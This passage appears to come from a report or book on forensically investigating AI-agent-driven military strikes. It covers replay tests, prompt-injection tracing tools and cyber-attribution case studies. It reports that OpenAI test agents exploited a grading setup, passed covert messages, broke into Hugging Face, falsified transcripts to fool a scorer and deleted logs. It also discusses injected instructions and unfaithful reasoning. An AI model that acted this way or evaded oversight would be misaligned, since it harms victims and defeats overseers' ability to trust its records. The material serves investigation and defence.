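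A government can avoid some of this by announcing only what it has confirmed. In July 1988, the United States could have said that the Vincennes had fired at an approaching aircraft it took for a fighter, and that an airliner was missing. It could have waited to release the crew's reports of speed and altitude until somebody had checked the tapes.

### If somebody had planted the data

The tapes showed the Vincennes crew's error because Aegis had received correct information and people had misread or misreported it. If an adversary had planted signals that made the Airbus appear to send an F-14's code and lose height, the tapes would have matched the crew's reports, and Fogarty might have concluded that the crew had read their instruments correctly.

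To find the deception, he would have had to compare the ship's tapes with records that the adversary had not reached. The Sides was tracking the same aircraft from 18 miles away. The airliner's recorder would have shown its real altitude, but Iran did not give it to him. If data was planted, investigators should therefore expect all the records that depend on the deceived system to agree with each other but not with outside records.

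This test is limited because a faulty sensor can produce the same pattern. The misaligned radar near Tehran recorded a target flying towards the city, while every outside source showed an airliner leaving. Investigators would need to know whether the crew had forgotten to realign the radar or somebody had changed the setting, and they could not learn this from the airliner's recorders. The same limit applies to the stray code in 1988. There is no sign that anyone sent it to deceive the ship, but investigators could not have ruled that out from the tapes alone.

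An adversary would also have to choose the moment. The Airbus left late, during a gun battle and after warnings of an Iranian attack, but nobody had arranged that combination. If false data arrived just as an airliner crossed a nervous crew's sector, the timing would deserve investigation. It wouldn't prove a plot, because a coincidence would leave much the same timeline as a planned attack.

### The records an agent would leave

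Suppose an AI agent had been summarising the air picture for Captain Rogers. Its context record should contain the altitudes it received, the sentence it wrote and the time of each. If it wrote "descending" while the figures were rising, investigators could find the contradiction in minutes, whereas Fogarty spent weeks examining the corresponding human error and never fully explained it. A simple program could also check the sentence against the figures before anyone acted on it.

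The context record would have the same gap as the Aegis tapes, because it wouldn't show which part of the summary Rogers had read before he fired unless his display also saved what it showed and when.

An agent also has no separate memory of the event to compare with its record. Fogarty had both testimony and tapes, so he could discover that people had remembered the right altitude but placed it at the wrong time. If investigators question an agent afterwards, its answer can't corroborate the records they give it, because the answer will come from those records, plus anything the model makes up.

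Outsiders would probably have less evidence too. Japanese and American listeners recorded the Soviet pilot because he was speaking by radio, and the calls that helped to convict Girkin were made on telephones that others could tap. Agents exchanging messages inside a closed military network leave much less for another country to intercept. Wreckage, bystanders' videos and civilian radar would still show that an aircraft had fallen and probably what had hit it, but the evidence of the agent's inputs would be on the servers of the state that fired.

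## Reconstructing why an agent acted

Investigators can give an AI agent the same information again with one report left out and see whether it makes the same decision, which nobody could do with the crew of the Vincennes. In the invented warehouse case, this could show whether the false post about army trucks led to the strike. The test works only if somebody has saved the agent's inputs, the model it used, and a way to run that model.

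### Saving the record

The first job is to copy the context record, which should include at least the following.

| What to save | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version and its settings, such as temperature | A later version may react differently to the same report |
| The system instructions (the agent's standing orders) and the analyst's request | The mistake may have come from the instructions |
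| Every item the agent retrieved, as it arrived, with its source, time and hash | The author may edit or delete the original |
| Each tool call and its result | The agent may have acted on a wrong result |
| What the operators saw, typed and approved | A person may have added or removed something |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the code, so if the saved post still produces the hash recorded on the day of the strike, nobody has altered it since.

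Staff should cut the agent off from weapons and networks at once, then copy its memory and logs before restarting or cleaning any machine. When OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had taken control of an internal server, responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and brought a rebuilt version online the next day. Armed forces might not be able to do without a targeting system for that long, so they would need a spare ready.

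### The timeline and the suspects

An item can have influenced the agent's recommendation only if the agent read it first. Investigators therefore need to know when each item's author published it, when it entered the archive and when the agent read it. If the liaison officer's report about the warehouse reached the agent after the agent made its recommendation, the report did not influence that recommendation, but it may have influenced the officer who approved the strike.

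Investigators then list the items that could have led to the recommendation. The list should include every item with a direct or implied claim that the warehouse is military, because a false claim may look completely ordinary, unlike a hidden command or a post from a nine-day-old account. Investigators should group copies with their original. If they remove the post but leave yesterday's summary of it in the agent's memory, the agent will still read the claim.

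### Running the decision again

A replay test runs the agent on its saved context record, with and without a suspect item. The agent works in a sealed copy of the system, where its tools return the saved results instead of contacting real databases or drones. If it makes a request it didn't make the first time, there is no saved result to return. Investigators can tell the agent that the tool is unavailable, but they should count those runs separately, because a real result might have changed the outcome.

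Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators run the warehouse case 400 times. The agent recommends a strike in 124 of the 200 runs that include the post and in 6 of the 200 that leave it out. The rates are 62% and 3%, and the gap of 59 percentage points is far too large to be luck. (The usual margin of error is about 7 points either way.)

The 3% also shows roughly how much the original recommendation depended on the post. If about 6 runs in 200 end in a recommendation without the post, then at most about 6 of the 124 recommendations would have happened without it. The other 118, or 95%, depended on the post.

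A single pair of runs, one with the post and one without, would have been poor evidence. At these rates, about 60% of such pairs would show the expected pattern, in which the agent recommends a strike only when the post is there. If the post had no effect and the agent recommended a strike in 62% of all runs, 24% of pairs would still show that pattern by chance.

Investigators should also replace the post with a harmless one of the same length. Removing any text shortens the input and moves everything after it, which can slightly change a model's answer.

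**These results show that the post influenced the agent, but not that anyone meant it to.** The replay would have given the same numbers if an honest villager had mistaken flour lorries for army trucks and written the same words, or if the post had been true. The test therefore doesn't change the odds that the post was a lie rather than an honest mistake. For the same reason, it can't show whether the opponent, a third party or the striking state wrote the post. A hidden command to the agent would be evidence of intent, but investigators would find that by reading the text.

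The officer who approved the strike now knows how it ended and can't repeat the decision without that knowledge. Investigators could show the saved display to other officers who haven't heard about the case, though those officers would know that no lives depended on their answer.

### Other causes

If the agent had instead recommended the strike in 118 of the 200 runs without the post, the post would explain very little, and investigators would have to look for another cause. For example, the model may have misread the satellite image. Investigators could check this by replaying the case with a clearer image or an analyst's written description.

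The instructions may also be at fault. Suppose the agent had standing orders to list any site with possible military use. If investigators changed the orders to require two separate sources for each site, and recommendations fell from 124 to 20 in 200 runs, the original orders would have been a cause too. The false post and the bad instruction could both have been necessary, so finding one doesn't rule out the other.

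An insider could have added the post to the archive, changed a setting or edited the standing orders. Investigators can compare the settings in the record with the approved ones and check who had access to each. Replaying the case with the approved settings would show whether the change mattered.

### Tracing an output to its inputs

Testing every item by replaying the case without it takes a lot of computing. For the 40 items in the warehouse case, 200 runs without each item and 200 with all of them would total 8,200 runs. Testing so many items also produces false leads. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of 40 harmless items would appear to matter by chance. Investigators can save time by using a tracing method to choose, say, five items to test, which would take only 1,200 runs.

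The simplest method removes one item at a time and measures how much less likely the same output becomes. It fails when two items contain the same claim. If investigators remove only the post, the agent can still find the trucks in the liaison officer's report, and vice versa, so neither item seems to matter. The opposite method gives the model each item alone. This detects the influence of repeated claims, but misses cases where the model needs to combine two items, such as a post that names the warehouse and an image that shows trucks there.

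The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, can handle both cases. A program adds the items one by one in different orders and averages how much each one raises the probability of the output. If either of two items is enough, only the first one added raises the probability. If the model needs both, only the second does. Each item comes first half the time, so each gets half the credit in both cases.

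Forty items can be ordered in far too many ways to try them all. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) reduce the work by measuring the influence of groups of texts, discarding the groups with little influence and splitting the others until single texts remain. They compared this method with others on two kinds of attack, planting five copies of an instruction or five false texts for each question. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

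| Method | Injected instructions found | Seconds per case | False texts found | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one text at a time | 13–18% | 182–464 | 24–34% | 19–33 |
| Test each text alone | 77–83% | 4–5 | 76–87% | about 2 |
| Shapley value, estimated | 55–63% | 418–1,043 | 72–82% | 108–152 |
| TracLLM | 77–84% | 359–645 | 79–89% | 96–144 |
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 16–22% | 2–3 | 62–74% | about 1 |

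Testing each text on its own was far faster than TracLLM and did almost as well, because each planted text was usually enough to produce the wrong answer. When Wang and colleagues split an attack across two texts that worked only together, testing each text on its own found 14% of the injected instructions, while TracLLM found 95%. For false facts, individual testing found 36% and TracLLM found 91%.

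TracLLM was set to list five texts in every case, so it would list five even if nobody had planted anything. When the attacker had planted only one, the list usually included it, but about four of the five listed texts had not been planted. Appearing on the list is therefore only a reason to run a replay test.

A newer method, *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), is faster because it uses numbers computed inside the model. As a language model produces each word, it gives every earlier piece of text an attention weight, which affects how much the model draws on that piece. *AttnTrace* averages only the highest weights in each text, since most words in a planted passage have little effect. It also repeats the measurement on random subsets of the texts, so that several planted texts don't divide the attention between them. On one dataset, 95% of the texts it identified were malicious,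 and it found 95% of those planted, compared with 80% on both measures for TracLLM. It took about 10 seconds per case, while TracLLM took more than 100.

AttnTrace needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a company may not provide. The paper suggests using an open model as a substitute, but the result then shows what influenced the substitute. A text that fooled the military's model might have had little effect on the substitute, so investigators would still need to run a replay on the original model.

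The paper also includes more specialised tools. PromptLocate searches a text for the injected instruction, so it can't find a false fact. RAGOrigin traces poisoned documents, but only in systems that answer from an archive.

An attacker who knows about these methods may try to evade them. AttnTrace reports that its method withstood one such attack, but the researchers designed that attack themselves, and outsiders may find a stronger one, as they did for most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. TracLLM is mathematically guaranteed to find the responsible texts if the output appears either whenever at least one of them is present or only when all of them are. The guarantee does not cover a real agent that recommends a strike in 62% of runs, because its behaviour fits neither condition.

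### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

The best public example of a large investigation into agents' actions concerns an incident with no planted input. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents looking for a way to cheat began leaving each other messages in a shared store of software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face.

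At first, Hugging Face had only its own side of the evidence. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring raised the alarm and that the company brought in outside forensic specialists. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions from logs on a computer that the attackers had used. The security company Elastic says that Hugging Face analysed the material with its own AI agents because the safeguards on commercial models had blocked it. A military investigator could easily have the same problem, since evidence of an injection attack includes the malicious instructions, which a model's safeguards may block.

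OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems led staff to an outside account where agents had stored files, including Hugging Face passwords or keys. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. While investigating, it had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. These matches were strong evidence because the companies had collected their records separately.

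OpenAI then hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its account of what the models had done, as it announced in July (OpenAI, 2026). It also invited two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

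By its second visit, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team sampled messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them, but most of those agents were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team found the exact action behind 93 and probably identified the agent behind another six.

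Military investigators could use the same check by taking a random sample of the strike requests that the headquarters received and looking for each one in the agent's record. Missing requests would reveal gaps that nobody would notice by reading the agent's record alone.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of why the agents had attacked. Hugging Face, which saw only their actions, believed they were trying to steal the answers to their test. METR found that most seemed more interested in how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the required answers but thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. The agents had formed this false belief after reading the published ExploitGym paper, so their misunderstanding of a genuine document helped cause the attack.

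The agents' motives are less certain than their actions. An AI program classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It judged that about 60% mainly wanted information about the scorer and 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' work, but the researchers didn't have time to check these judgements carefully.

### False entries in the agents' own logs

The agents tried to falsify their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. They found ways to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, or to show a false result. METR found clear examples in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of these examples were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people. METR couldn't rule out having missed subtler changes.

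Agents also edited and deleted log files on their own machines, but this didn't affect the transcripts that investigators used, because a separate system recorded them. For the same reason, a military agent's context record should be kept on a machine that the agent can't write to directly. The receiving system should also keep its own copy of every tool call. If the agent's record shows a request for a map but the strike system's copy shows that it received coordinates, the mismatch would expose the false entry.

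The message board was less secure. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the computers it ran on. METR saw agents try to change or delete messages but found no case where they succeeded. It considered serious tampering unlikely but could not rule it out.

The researchers had more material than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One agent missed a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. The team saw no sign of deliberate lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. A military inquiry should, where it can, use a different model from the one under investigation, and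 have people read the passages on which its conclusions depend.

OpenAI also controlled the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details from the team's report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the team to look only at 7 to 13 July. But agents had been leaving each other messages since May. The team says that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the team's conclusions.

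The team couldn't run a replay test to see whether an agent would have joined the attack if it had never found the message board. OpenAI had taken the sensible precaution of deactivating and encrypting the unreleased research model that had driven most of the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. For a dangerous model, this would probably require a sealed room and a copy that can't reach any network.

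### When the record is not enough

Some evidence is lost by accident. During the ExploitGym tests, machines sometimes reset, erasing an agent's recent activity and its memory of that activity. One agent later noticed messages on the board that it had written but couldn't remember sending. METR estimated that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. METR's transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the team estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time, and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The estimates were accurate enough to follow a four-day intrusion, but in an air-defence case an error of a minute could reverse the order of events.

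A military may update its agent every few weeks, and a company may withdraw the old model. Running the record on the new version only shows what that version would do. If the new version rejects the false post, it may simply be a better model than the one that recommended the strike.

Replays also vary because models choose words partly at random. They often vary even when the temperature is set to zero, which is supposed to prevent this. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave one model the same question 1,000 times at zero temperature and received 80 different answers. The server was processing varying numbers of requests together, which slightly changed its arithmetic. Investigators therefore need many runs at the original settings, because lowering the temperature to get a steadier result would mean testing a different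 system.

Reading the reasoning that the agent wrote at the time would be much quicker, but that reasoning may leave out what influenced the agent. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models may mention such influences more often. Even so, reasoning that never mentions the warehouse post is weak evidence that the post had no effect. A clear statement that the agent relied on the post is more useful, because investigators can test it.

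Investigators may also lack permission to read a secret intercept that the agent used, and the agency that owns it may refuse to store it in the record. If they replay the case without the intercept, they leave out an input that might explain the strike. Staff with the right clearance could run the full test and release only the counts, such as 124 of 200 and 6 of 200. Outsiders would then have to trust those staff, or agree on someone with clearance to watch them.

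### Evidence of an injection that never happened

A commander who ordered an unlawful strike, or a company whose model made a mistake, would have a reason to blame a hacker. Someone could add a hidden instruction to the context record after the strike and then claim to have found it. A replay test might support the false account, because the instruction could cause the agent to strike in the replay even though the agent never read it before the real strike.

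Hashes are the best defence against this. The system can calculate a hash of the whole record every few minutes, include the previous hash in each new calculation, and send the result to a separate headquarters. If anyone later adds a sentence to the record, every hash from that point on will change and no longer match the headquarters' copy. Matching hashes show only that nobody has changed the record since it was hashed, not that it was complete or true to begin with.

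Someone could also plant a crude injection beforehand as a decoy for investigators. Suppose the agent recommends the strike in 124 of 200 runs with the hidden text and 121 of 200 without it. The text made almost no difference, so something else caused the recommendation.

| What happened | Was the text in the record at the time? | Does removing it change the replay? |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider injected the agent | Yes | Yes |
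| Somebody planted a decoy that didn't work | Yes | No |
| Somebody added the text afterwards | No | Perhaps |
| The striking state injected its own agent | Yes | Yes |

The first and last rows are the same. A state that wanted an excuse could plant a hidden instruction in its own agent's input before the strike, keep every hash intact and invite investigators to run the replay. The investigators would correctly find that the instruction had caused the recommendation. To expose the trick, they would have to find out who planted it.

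## Finding who planted the input

A replay test can show that a false post led an agent to recommend a strike, but not who wrote the post. Establishing who was responsible for an act, and with what confidence, is called attribution. Most attribution methods come from cyber security, where investigators usually have malicious code and hijacked servers to examine, but someone who writes a false post may leave neither.

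### What investigators look for

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe several kinds of evidence that an intrusion can leave.

- **Infrastructure.** Attackers need servers, domain names and accounts, and often reuse them to save money. This can link one operation to another, and a rented server may lead to registration records.
- **Code.** Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, shared modules with a later spying program called Duqu. Few people had access to that code, so researchers were fairly sure that both had the same authors. Code that anyone can download reveals much less.
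- **Working habits.** American prosecutors noted that the tools of five accused Chinese officers stopped checking for instructions at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Such schedules are easy to fake.
- **Victims and targets.** One spying program searched its victims' computers for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which suggested an interest in politics, not money.
- **Mistakes.** The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he had used years earlier in a post that gave his real name.

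Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three layers. Technical analysts work out how the attack happened. Operational analysts combine those findings with other information to work out what kind of attacker and campaign they face. At the strategic level, senior analysts and leaders judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one layer to the next, because analysts can learn from a log how an intruder got in but not what a government wanted. Information also passes in both directions between the layers. For example, technicians may use a political tip to decide where to look.

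Human and signals intelligence (informants and intercepted communications) therefore matter most for the later questions. When somebody broke into American military and research networks in the late 1990s, investigators started with computer evidence, then added intercepts and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. The combined evidence let them blame the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

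Public evidence is sometimes enough to identify an attacker. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike linked a hacker's username to a man called Chen Ping, then found Chen's online photo album. The researcher used military hats and buildings in the pictures to connect him to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

Investigators should also state how sure they are. *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018), from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, defines three levels of confidence. High confidence means the evidence puts the conclusion beyond reasonable doubt, with no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, with only a circumstantial case for anyone else. Low confidence means more than half of the evidence points one way, but there are significant gaps. Each level applies to a single claim, so a government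 can have high confidence that a message was forged but low confidence about who forged it.

### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website went down, and spectators could not print their tickets. Analysts soon found that the malware, which they called Olympic Destroyer, resembled the work of several known groups.

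Talos, the research team of the network company Cisco, collected the conflicting clues. The wiper, the part that destroys files, worked much like one from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Another part shared 18.5% of its code with a tool used by APT3, a Chinese group, but both contained code from a public password-stealing program. The malware also had a function for making encryption keys, which another company had seen only in malware from APT10, another Chinese group.

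The best clue was in the wiper's "Rich header", a list of the tools used to build a program, which Microsoft's programming software adds to the finished file. It was identical to the header in an older Lazarus program. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, noticed the match on 13 February but thought it too good to be true and did not announce a link. Its analysts found that somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program, because it did not fit the rest of the file. The header listed tools from Visual Studio 6, a product of the 1990s, but the program contained startup code from Visual Studio 2010 and referred to a component that did not exist in the 1990s.

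Kaspersky also found a second version of the wiper whose header looked genuine. Its timestamp was less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang, and this version no longer waited an hour before shutting a computer down. Kaspersky thinks the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge the header. A timestamp can be false, but somebody uploaded the file to a public scanning service about three hours after the stated time, which supports the timestamp. Kaspersky published its findings on 8 March, when Russia was already a suspect. This put Kaspersky in an awkward position as a Russian company, but it also published codes identifying both files, which let others repeat the check.

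The discovery that the header was forged discredited the best evidence against North Korea but did not identify the forger. Talos had concluded in February that the software evidence alone was not enough to identify the attackers. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* noted that they had used a privacy service and a hosting company previously linked to APT28, a Russian-speaking group, but still described the attribution as unresolved.

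Before Kaspersky published, unnamed American intelligence officials had gone further and blamed the Olympic hack on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. They said the GRU had used North Korean internet addresses as a disguise, according to a Washington Post report relayed in SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018). The officials may have had intercepts or human sources, but the public could not check.

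In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six GRU officers over a series of attacks and accused two of them of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. The charges are still allegations. All six officers belonged to Unit 74455, also known as Sandworm, but analysts usually link APT28 to a different GRU unit. If the charges are right, the hosting habits correctly pointed to the GRU but to the wrong unit within it.

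### TV5Monde, 2015

In April 2015, intruders took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted messages supporting Islamic State on its social media pages. A group calling itself CyberCaliphate claimed responsibility, and people at first believed it, according to Hackread's *From TV5Monde to Govt*. Jihadist gunmen had murdered 12 people at the Paris magazine Charlie Hebdo three months earlier, so the claim fitted what the public already feared.

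In June, the security company FireEye said that CyberCaliphate's website used the same block of internet addresses as APT28, and a name server and registrar that APT28 had used before. The French magazine L'Express reported that the official inquiry was also turning towards Russian hackers. Shared hosting is weak evidence by itself, since unrelated customers may use the same company. But the overlap was a reason to doubt the claim, and it came to light through examining how the supposed jihadists had published their message.

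France did not publicly blame the GRU until 29 April 2025, in the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025). This was the first time France had accused Russia on the basis of its own intelligence, according to Global Voices' *France accuses Russia of cyberattacks on public services* (2025). Governments also time accusations for when they will be useful, so outsiders can't tell how much of the ten-year delay was due to the investigation.

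### Turla, disclosed in 2019

Turla is a spying group that many researchers link to Russia. In January 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on its use of two hacking tools, Neuron and Nautilus. In October 2019, the NCSC and America's National Security Agency (NSA) revealed that the tools were Iranian. Turla had broken into an Iranian group's systems and was using that group's tools and servers to spy on others. SC Media reported that the campaign spanned 18 months and more than 35 countries.

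A victim who found an Iranian tool on its network would naturally suspect Iran, even if Turla had used it. An analyst who had watched Turla use the tool might wrongly assume that Turla had written it.

The order of connections to a spying implant revealed Turla's involvement. The NSA's *Turla Group Exploits Iranian APT To Expand Coverage Of Victims* (2019) describes cases in which the implant was apparently installed from an address associated with Iranian hackers, and Turla's own servers later connected to it. Some victims also had Snake, Turla's usual malware, on their networks.

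The NCSC judged that the Iranians were "almost certainly not aware of, or complicit with" Turla's activity, as quoted in Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks*. It would be hard to be that sure from connection records alone, because two groups working together might have left the same connections, so the agencies may have had other intelligence. The security company Symantec had uncovered part of the operation by June 2019 without a government's resources, when it found Turla using the Iranian group's tools and servers against one organisation in the Middle East.

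Turla may not have intended to frame Iran. The NCSC said Turla was pursuing its own intelligence needs, and the group had gained a ready-made set of victims as well as a disguise.

### When the evidence is plain text

A false post about army trucks has no header that investigators can check, and it does not connect to its author's server. It may also have passed through several innocent people. For example, a resident might repeat it, a local news site might quote the resident, and a liaison officer might summarize the article in a report. The first person investigators can identify may have believed the post.

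Writing style has never been strong evidence of who wrote something. In 2014, Spanish slang in the Careto spyware suggested that native speakers wrote it, but Rid and Buchanan warned that a sophisticated attacker could fake such clues fairly easily. A language model can now write the same lie in the style of a farmer, a soldier or another country's propagandist within seconds, so investigators should give style almost no weight.

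Investigators can still work back to the earliest copy of the text and the account that published it, then ask the platform for its records. A platform based in a hostile country may refuse, but several traces may survive.

| Trace | What it can prove | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Account history:** creation date, older posts, log-in addresses, payments | Which account posted first, and which other accounts share its details | Somebody can buy or steal an old account and connect through another country |
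| **Placement timing** | Whether the text appeared before the event it describes, or just before the agent collected new material | Coincidence, or a wrong clock |
| **Knowledge of the target's system** | That the author knew an unpublished detail, such as an internal tool's name | Insiders, contractors and the striking state know it too, and others may have stolen it |
| **Earlier tests** | That somebody was trying to influence a machine | A careful author tests on a private copy and leaves nothing in public |
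| **An AI company's records** | Which customer account produced the text | A model running on the author's own computer leaves no such records |

The best evidence that the warehouse post was a lie and not a villager's mistake would be that its author had tested similar posts earlier. An honest witness would be unlikely to make the same claim about three other buildings in slightly different words, from the same account or one sharing its recovery email. The tests wouldn't show which country the author worked for, but each one is another place where the author may have forgotten to hide something. Turla also tested the Iranian tools first, on victims it had already compromised with Snake.

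Signs of inside knowledge help investigators more in finding the author of a hidden command than the author of a false fact. If a command names one of the agent's internal tools, the suspects are limited to people who could have learned that name. A false report about where ammunition is stored doesn't narrow the list in the same way, because anyone could guess that an army wants that information.

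A clue such as a log-in address loses much of its value if somebody would want to forge it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the opponent and a third party are equally likely to have planted the post, and that the account's log-in address is in the opponent's country. The opponent would carelessly leave such an address in 30% of cases, and a third party would use one by chance in 1%. The likelihood ratio is 30, so the probability that the opponent is responsible is 97%. If there is also a 20% chance that a third party would deliberately connect through that country, the chance of finding the address if a third party did it rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 21%. The likelihood ratio then falls to 1.4, and the probability that the opponent is responsible falls to 59%.

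An intercepted call in which the opponent's officers discuss the post before it appears would be much stronger evidence, because to forge it a third party would have to get a false conversation into the opponent's own communications. Secret intelligence can therefore matter more when the planted input is plain text than it did for Olympic Destroyer, where anyone with the file could expose the forgery.

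AI companies may hold a new kind of evidence in their logs. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and Ben Chayim, 2026) proposes a way to trace a harmful agent to the customer account that runs it. Somebody who encounters the agent gives it text with a distinctive marker in it, and the company that hosts the agent's model searches its logs for that marker. The paper reports that this also works when the agent's operator tries to alter the text. A company could search its logs for the warehouse post in a similar way to see whether a customer had asked its model to write it. The search might fail if somebody had reworded the post by hand, and the account it found might belong to somebody whose password had been stolen.

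Investigators should copy all of this before they publicly expose the account. According to Rid and Buchanan, the operators of Careto began dismantling their servers within an hour of Kaspersky's report. Deleting a few social media accounts would be quicker. How the author deletes accounts can also be a clue. If a dozen apparently unrelated accounts disappear in the same minute, one person or program probably controlled them.

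### When an agent does the hacking

An adversary may instead break into an archive to plant a false report. The break-in leaves the usual evidence of an intrusion, but an AI agent may have carried it out. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80–90% of the work. Anthropic attributed the attacks with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Unlike the victims, Anthropic could see what the attackers had asked Claude to do, but it published few technical details for outsiders to check.

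Agents could also make it easier to imitate a known group. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the published profiles of five state-linked hacking groups, including Lazarus and APT28. The agents attacked two simulated networks, one corporate and one military, ten times each. On the corporate network, 55–80% of the techniques an agent used appeared in its assigned group's profile. *Synthetic APTs* concludes that false-flag operations are now "trivially accessible" to anyone with a suitable model.

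Balassone and colleagues call the imitations too generic for a defender to tell apart. All 20 attacks began with the same scanning and password guessing, whichever group the agent was imitating. Agents used only 4–34% of the relevant techniques in their profiles, and they did not reproduce the groups' custom malware or encrypted control channels. The 55–80% overlap doesn't measure the chance of fooling an analyst, which the researchers didn't test, and many groups share common techniques anyway. The experiments used one attacking model, and several of the researchers work for a company that sells AI security tools. If real attackers use similar agents, investigators will probably see more attacks that match no particular group. Hugging Face saw such an attack in July 2026, before the intruders turned out to be OpenAI's test agents.

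Researchers are also using AI for attribution. *AURA* (2025) presents a team of AI agents that draw on stored knowledge about threat groups. Mezzi and colleagues, cited by Balassone and colleagues, found that language models gave inconsistent and overconfident answers about who was behind an attack, especially when they had few labelled examples. A model may also have learned from old reports with mistakes, such as calling Neuron a Russian tool.

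Checking whether the evidence is consistent is a safer job for an agent. Software could compare every file's header with its contents, or look for a log-in that happened before the account was supposedly created. People can verify each mismatch it finds. An attribution agent may also read instructions that the forger left in the evidence, so staff should isolate the agent from tools and networks.

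### Whether a careful forger wins

Rid and Buchanan believe that attackers can no longer count on staying anonymous, because investigators have been identifying them for years and a single mistake may reveal everything. Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky took the opposite view after the Olympic Destroyer attack. "Attribution is not just difficult, it's getting impossible," he told reporters, according to The Japan Times (2018). He expected the industry to make many mistakes.

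The three cases support Rid and Buchanan about the final result, but the delays were long.

| Case | Public evidence against the false trail | Official public accusation | Was non-technical intelligence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Destroyer | 27 days after the attack | 2 years and 8 months | Not to expose the forgery, but probably to name the GRU so early |
| TV5Monde | About 2 months | 10 years | Not for the first doubts, but France says it used its own intelligence |
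| Turla | 17 months after the NCSC's first report | 21 months after it | Unclear, but it may have shown that Iran was not involved |

India bombed Pakistan 12 days after the 2019 suicide attack in Kashmir, so even the fastest of these findings could have come too late in a crisis. Rid and Buchanan write that political events may move faster than the investigation, and that less time means worse attribution. As with staged border incidents, the most successful forgeries may also be missing from the record.

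But investigators can start to doubt the evidence against a suspect long before they can name the attacker. Kaspersky distrusted the Lazarus header within four days of the attack, just over three weeks before it published its proof. A government deciding whether to retaliate only has to recognise that the case against the obvious suspect is weak; it doesn't have to know who did it.

A forger's job is harder if the aim is to start a war between two countries, because the forger has to produce one convincing wrong answer before anyone has checked it. Contradictory clues, like those left by the makers of the Olympic Destroyer malware, are enough for somebody who only wants to escape punishment. Plain text gives the forger fewer details to get wrong, but it also gives investigators less evidence against the country being framed. Under the American definitions of confidence levels, a new account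 and a foreign log-in address wouldn't justify even moderate confidence.

A careful forger is most likely to succeed when leaders accept weak evidence because people have died and the public wants somebody punished. Staff can reduce this risk by giving a separate confidence level for each claim. In the warehouse case, they might report high confidence that the post caused the agent's recommendation, moderate confidence that its author meant to deceive, and low confidence that the opponent was behind it. They should also say what evidence could change the last judgement, such as the platform's log-in records, and when they expect to receive it.

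## Judging a claim that a system was hijacked

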